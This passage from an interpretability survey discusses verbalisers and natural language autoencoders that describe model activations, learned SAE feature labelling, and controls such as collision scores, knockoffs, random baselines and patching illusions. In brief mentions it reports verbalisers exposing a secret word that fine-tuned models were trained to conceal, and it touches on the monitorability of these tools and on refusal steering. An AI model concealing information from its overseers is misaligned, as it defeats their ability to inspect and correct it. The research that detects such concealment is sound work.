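Both models start as copies of the target model, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ comes from. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, which raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The first stage matters because the objective does not require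 readable text. Without it, some early runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The descriptions carry information that the target model uses. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the verbaliser's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the two outputs. The steering worked about half the time, producing endings such as "like a ferocious mouse".

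But many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text does not mention. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, probably because "a text about Porto" could help to rebuild an activation from a text about Lisbon. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly describes false claims whose wording the reconstruction depends on.

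### Giving the verbaliser an SAE feature

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalisers on whole activations, each of which combines many features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a Decode Research blog post, Lin and Chanin (2026) instead gave one of these verbalisers a single feature's SAE decoder direction. The verbaliser "sometimes" wrote a reasonable explanation that matched the feature's top activating texts. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it works.

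They also tried using the two models to score existing labels. One method passed a label through the reconstructor and compared the result with the decoder direction. This is the closest equivalent of the original training objective, but it almost always gave a very low score. Comparing the label with the verbaliser's text worked somewhat better, but that measures whether the two descriptions agree, not whether either is right.

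Verbalisers can handle unfamiliar inputs other than single features. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave them the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models.

A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 had a less encouraging result. It used the verbaliser on whole activations, so it still needed activating texts. For each of 40 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for Gemma 3 27B, the verbaliser described the model's activation at the peak token of each of the five texts with the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then summarised the five descriptions as a label. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels directly from the five texts. The two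 kinds of label scored about the same on detection and fuzzing, both close to chance.

The author suggests that labels based on the top five texts miss what weaker examples have in common. The verbaliser's layer is also about two-thirds of the way through the model, so its descriptions may reflect the input less closely, and these scores measure only how well a description matches the input. The first explanation is incomplete, because the test used the sixth to fifteenth strongest activating texts, which are not weak examples. For one feature, the top three texts were about selling on the website Redbubble, but the seventh was a software release note and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

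It seems more likely that most of the features had no clear pattern to describe. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from another layer of the same model, using an SAE of the same size. For 155, the top texts had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. If 45 in 200 is typical, a sample of 40 would contain about nine features that any method could label well, so the experiment is weak evidence about which method is better.

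### SAEVerbalizer: learning from good labels

Meng and colleagues trained their own verbaliser, SAEVerbalizer, on the Neuronpedia labels that passed their quality filter. To pass, a feature and its label needed grades of at least 4 out of 5 for consistency and specificity, and the label had to match at least 87.5% of the activating examples.

The verbaliser is a Gemma 3 model with a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:". At the layer the SAE belongs to, the method adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations of the last four tokens of the formatted prompt:

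$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_f}{\|d_f\|}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors at those four positions, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. If the average length is 100, every feature is added with a length of 20, whatever the original length of its decoder direction. Fine-tuning changes only the layers after this point, so the direction keeps the meaning it had in the original model.

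Meng and colleagues tested the verbaliser on features it had not seen in training. A language model compared each new label with the one on Neuronpedia, and the table gives the percentage that agreed. "Gold" features are those that got 5 for both grades. The last column covers low-numbered gold features, which this SAE's training prioritises.

| Verbaliser and layer | Training pairs | Training standard | Gold | Gold, low numbers |
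|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24,000 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 24,000 | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 24,000 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |

Without this training, a model almost never names the concept, but 1,500 examples are enough to teach much of the skill. Larger models do better. Results are also better at earlier layers, perhaps because more of the model remains to turn the direction into words. The best verbaliser also worked on a smaller SAE for the same layer without further training, with 65.9% agreement on gold features.

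These scores come from a lenient judge and easy test features. The judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, or just strongly associated with it, so "water" would count as a match for "rain". The test features all have a coherent pattern and a good existing label. SAEVerbalizer was trained only on such features, so it had no examples of features without a clear concept, and it will probably write fluent labels for those anyway.

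Meng and colleagues also do not compare their labels with example-based ones on detection or fuzzing. They show some cases where the verbaliser's label fits the activating texts more closely, but they selected these cases by hand. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser's is "forever", the word on which the feature is consistently most active.

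SAEVerbalizer's advantage in compute is clearer, though the paper doesn't measure it per label. Training the 27B verbaliser took about two hours on four A100 GPUs. Each new label then takes one short prompt and at most 15 generated tokens, and a new SAE needs no corpus scan. However, the training labels came from example-based labelling, so SAEVerbalizer saves compute only when it labels many further features.

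### A direct comparison with example-based labels

Pepper and colleagues do make the comparison that is missing for SAEVerbalizer. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which rescales the direction and adds a constant vector before it enters the prompt:

$$f(d) = \alpha d + b$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, this adapter has 4,097 parameters. A larger version adds a correction that depends on the direction. The table shows results for one family of SAEs. The last column shows the percentage of the texts written from a label in which the feature activated at all. Every method had six attempts per feature.

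| Source of the label | Detection (F1) | Texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.722 | 36.6% |
| Activating examples, plus five paraphrases | 0.712 | 41.1% |
| No adapter training | 0.577 | 30.1% |
| Larger adapter | 0.722 | 44.6% |
| Small adapter trained on another SAE | 0.677 | 47.6% |

The larger adapter ties with example-based labels at recognising activating texts and does better at producing them, even though it was trained on example-based labels. This is possibly because errors in individual training labels partly cancel out when the adapter fits thousands of them. The small adapter does best at producing activating texts but worse at recognising them, as we would expect if its labels are accurate but too narrow.

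The constant vector $b$ accounts for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the training labels' wording. Because $b$ is the same for every feature, it can't contain information about any particular feature. Much of what the adapter learns is therefore what labels look like in general.

### SAEExplainer: learning from activations

A verbaliser that only imitates labels also learns their mistakes. *SAEExplainer* first trains an explainer to imitate labels, then uses the target model's activations to correct it. The explainer writes six candidate labels for a feature, and another model writes four short texts from each. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. The method trains the explainer to prefer the best candidate over one that scored clearly lower, then repeats the process with the improved explainer.

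For one feature, the label began as "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. After two rounds it was about the tags for superscript, and all of them did. These are the results for 300 unseen features in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The first column counts texts that reach half of the feature's recorded maximum, and the other two are the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues:

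| Source of the label | Texts that activate the feature | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 49.0 | 69.3 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 71.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 |

The human test is better evidence than the first column, which resembles the training reward. Three people used each label to choose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They were right for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would give 25.

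The reward, like SAGE's test with new texts, never penalises labels that are too narrow. In one experiment, choosing from more candidates per feature made the generated texts activate the feature more often but lowered the output score, which the paper attributes to narrower labels.

### Whose associations are they?

The main doubt about all these methods is that a verbaliser is itself a language model, so its descriptions may come from its own knowledge and associations instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalisers on questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbaliser that read Llama 3's activations was right 64% of the time, and plain Llama 3 got the same score from the original text without activations. In a second experiment, where the verbaliser and its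 target had different knowledge, the verbaliser often answered from its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the verbaliser's knowledge and the target's are especially hard to separate in a Natural Language Autoencoder, because both models start from the same base model.

An SAE direction does not come from one particular text, so the verbaliser can't recover the input and answer from that. But it can still infer a rough meaning from the direction and fill in the rest. If it associates the direction of Ronge and colleagues' "coff" feature with coffee, its label will be as wrong as the existing one and sound just as plausible.

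These models also receive a feature's decoder direction, which belongs to its output side, but are trained on labels that mostly describe the texts that activate it. A verbaliser therefore has to infer the input side from the output side. DAFI's results showed that the two sides often differ in meaning, so a label generated from a direction needs a test on each side.

Suppose a verbaliser labels feature 412 "rain and flooding". Neither agreement with a reference label of "rain" nor SAEExplainer's reward would reveal whether "flooding" belongs in the label, because texts about rain and flooding also contain rain. The input-side test therefore needs texts about flooding without rain, such as a burst dam on a dry day. If the feature is inactive on those texts but active on texts about drizzle, flooding does not activate it.

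To test the feature's effect on output, one can amplify it on neutral prompts and check whether the logits of words such as "flood" rise along with those of words such as "wet". Longer continuations are weaker evidence, because a model that has started to write about rain may then write about floods through the same association that caused the verbaliser's error. If flooding fails both the input and output tests, the verbaliser probably added it, and it should not be in the label.

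## Controls that every link should pass

A label that passes both input and output tests can still mislead. Dozens of other features might fit it equally well, or the match might be a coincidence that turned up because thousands of features were searched. The steering test might also change the answer in a way that never happens in the unedited model. These problems can affect any link, whether a person, an agent or a verbaliser wrote the label.

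### Does the label pick out one feature?

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. According to the researchers' notes, some of these are active in algebra or scientific text and others predict "are" and "were", so they do not seem interchangeable.

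McCann calls this problem *descriptive collision* and measures it in bits. Singling out one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ yes-or-no questions. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, then $\log_2 n_a$ questions remain after someone has read the label. On average, the labels therefore provide this much information:

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Suppose that four of eight weather features have the label "rain", two have "snow", one has "fog" and one has "wind". Identifying one of the eight features takes 3 bits. If its label is known, an average of $\frac{4}{8} \times 2 + \frac{2}{8} \times 1 = 1.25$ bits are still needed, so the labels provide 1.75 bits, or 58% of the total. In McCann's data, the labels provide 6.65 of 9.5 bits, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

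The 82.1% is probably not typical of a whole dictionary. The labels come from a project whose topics included subject-verb agreement in models, and the 15 most common all concern number or gender. The data also combine two models and many layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. McCann accepts that such repetition can be harmless. However, the count misses some collisions because it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels.

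Detection scores do not reveal collisions, because detection does not test whether a label fits a similar feature just as well. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to test this. The method pairs each feature with its neighbours, the features whose activating texts overlap most with its own. A judge then compares a text that activates only the feature with one that activates only a neighbour, and decides which fits the label better. If a feature is active on rain and its neighbour on thunder, the label "bad weather" would fit both texts and score about 0.5, while "rain" would score higher. McCann has not yet tried the method with a judge and estimates that it takes about 32 times as much judging as detection, so it is more practical for a single important link than for a whole dictionary.

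### Could the match be a coincidence?

Searching a large dictionary makes accidental matches more likely. For example, each hidden test in SAEScientist-Bench has 8 texts with the concept and 12 without it. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 texts out of 20, so a feature with random activations has a 1 in 125,970 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. The dictionary has 131,072 features, so if all their activations were random, we would expect about one feature to get a perfect score. Real activations are not random, and most are zero on a short text, so the true number will differ. But a perfect score is weaker evidence for a feature selected as the best of 131,072 than for one chosen in advance.

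Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method for this problem to SAEs. For each feature, the method generates a *knockoff*, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features. It generates the copy without using the concept labels, so the copy can't contain any information about the concept that the real features lack. A classifier then predicts the concept from the real features and the copies together, and each feature gets a score:

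$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the copy. If a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the concept, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method keeps features that score at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

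$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept. For example, if 40 features score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 4/40 = 0.1, which is just good enough for $q = 0.1$.

Enkhbayar searched the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia 70M for ones related to sentiment, using 4,096 movie review sentences. With $q = 0.1$, the method kept 129 of them. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the method can also leave out a feature if its effect is too weak to detect in this sample or if another feature carries the same information.

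The 10% limit also applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false discoveries. The limit holds only if the copies have the same distribution as the real features. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but in most SAEs, activations are never negative and are often exactly zero.

If a search ends with one feature, a simpler safeguard is to choose the feature with one set of labelled texts and test it once on another. Knockoffs are more useful for researchers who want to report a whole list of features. Neither method shows that the model uses the features.

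### Would a random model or a random SAE do as well?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, feature labels got similar fuzzing scores whether the weights were trained or random, even though a random model has learned nothing from text. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

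Feature labels may score well in a random model because a word such as "rain" still has the same embedding each time, and the random layers always transform it by the same rules. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "rain" that fits the label "the word rain". Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 2 bits for one equally active on four. Entropy rose towards the later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones.

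Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that the result exposes a weakness in the scoring, because single-token features are the easiest to label. They also cited an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the model's features were active on a single token, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for the others.

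Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. They also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. For an individual link, a useful check is whether the feature just detects particular words. The token injection test, for example, checks this for supposed reasoning features.

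*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and restricts the SAE instead. Besides SAEs whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values, it tests a "soft-frozen" version, whose decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows some of the results, which come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels:

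| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version is the closest match overall, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to it. Two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning, and the encoder trains freely. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, and only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had label scores above 0.7.

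The paper presents its findings as a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading with an audit of SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, which found its measures noisier and worse at separating SAEs than the field assumes. Similar scores therefore don't prove that two SAEs are equally good.

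*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. The test leaves out correlations found in real activations, but the result suggests that a rare concept may lack a feature even in an SAE that reconstructs activations well.

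### Does the edit use the model's own route?

Steering tests have a different weakness. Adding back the reconstruction error and comparing the feature with a random direction rule out some false explanations of an effect, but they don't show that the edit works by the route the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three values and computes its output from them:

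$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input $x$. The value $h_1$ contains $x$ but does not affect the output. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

Researchers often test such a network by *activation patching*, which copies all or part of an activation from one run into another. Suppose that the input is 3, and we copy the part along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5:

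$$h' = (3, 0, 3) + \big((2, 0, 2) \cdot v\big)\,v = (4, 1, 3)$$

The output is $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. But $h_3$, which normally carries the number, is still 3. The patch took the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which the output ignores, and put it into $h_2$, which is normally inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an encoder with this direction could track the input without identifying the route that produces the output. A feature like this would pass tests on both the input and output sides.

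To detect the problem, researchers can split the direction into the part that later computation uses and the part it doesn't, then patch only the part it uses. If this has about the same effect as patching the full direction, the original effect is probably genuine. In the toy network, patching $h_2$ alone has no effect because $h_2$ is zero in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the task, a sentence mentions Mary and John going shopping and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model continues with "Mary". They trained directions to carry the order of the two names, then patched between sentences with the names swapped. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the patch reversed the preference on average.

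| What the patch copies | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the direction has a large effect even though copying the whole activation doesn't help at all, and most of that effect disappears when the ignored part is removed. In the residual stream, most of the effect remains, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction a faithful representation. They think the residual stream is less prone to this illusion, which would help the many pipelines that use residual-stream SAEs.

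In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the three axes would make $v$ the direction that carries the number. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix separate components.

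*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes using the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposing effect, as seems to happen in GPT-2's MLP. In a test on Qwen2.5 0.5B, one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match a target effect instead of maximizing its effect. Pipelines that keep the features with the largest steering effects may have a similar bias.

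But this check can miss the problem. In the toy network, copying only the part of the activation along $v$ raises the output by 2, and so does copying the whole activation, so the misleading direction would pass.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature that the model does use. Suppose a model predicts "umbrella" if either feature 412 or feature 500 is active, and both are active on a text about rain. Setting either one alone to zero doesn't change the prediction, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero would reveal their role.

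*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one attention layer from a language model, another compensates for part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a similar finding from GPT-2's name task. When researchers remove the attention heads that copy the correct name, a backup head takes over, and heads that normally work against that name weaken.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this opposition already exists in the unedited model and is not a repair triggered by the damage. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a word's logit, and another component responds by subtracting 1. Removing the feature also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 2, and the test understates the feature's direct contribution. A weak result from removing one feature is therefore not enough to reject a link. Researchers can also remove several related features together,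 or activate the feature on a text without the concept.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Which controls a link needs depends on what someone wants to claim about it. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence separately for four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Selected activating examples | Correct predictions on new texts with and without the concept | Hard negatives, counterexamples and comparisons with similar features |
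| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Tests on other kinds of data, equal supervision for the baseline, and checks for confounding and data leaks |
| The feature has a role in the model's computation | Joint activation with other features, or edits without controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative routes |
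| The feature can control behaviour | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Fair comparisons with other methods, and tests of robustness and lasting effects |

A link can have strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Editing the toy network along $v$ controls its output perfectly, and this predicted effect would count as moderate evidence that the direction has a role in the computation. Only a test of alternative routes shows that the direction normally has no such role.

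Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the type of evidence limits what researchers can claim, however much of it they collect. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions, which for feature 412 might be:

- **Association:** Is the feature active when a text mentions rain? Activating examples and detection scores help to answer this.
- **Intervention:** Does amplifying the feature make words about rain more likely across a set of prompts? This takes a steering test.
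- **Counterfactual:** In one particular text where the model wrote "umbrella", would it have written something else if the feature had been inactive?

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, activations that predict when a model will refuse a request contain information about refusing, but the model may not use that information. If changing the activations causes refusals, the edit works under the tested conditions, but it may not work on new jailbreaks or act through the model's usual mechanism. Joshi and colleagues consider the claim that a feature corresponds to the concept in its label to be counterfactual, but label scores provide only evidence of association.

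More evidence also doesn't help if it fits every remaining explanation equally well. If every text about rain in a dataset is also gloomy, researchers can't tell from those texts whether feature 412 represents rain or gloom, however many they collect. To distinguish the two, they could test the feature on a cheerful text about rain.

Counterfactual questions are in one respect easier to answer for neural networks than for people. A researcher can run exactly the same text again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Deciding which change corresponds to the absence of a concept is harder. Setting feature 412 to zero shows what the model would have written without that feature, but not without any representation of rain, because other features may carry that information too, just as the feature for "short" also carries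 "starts with S".
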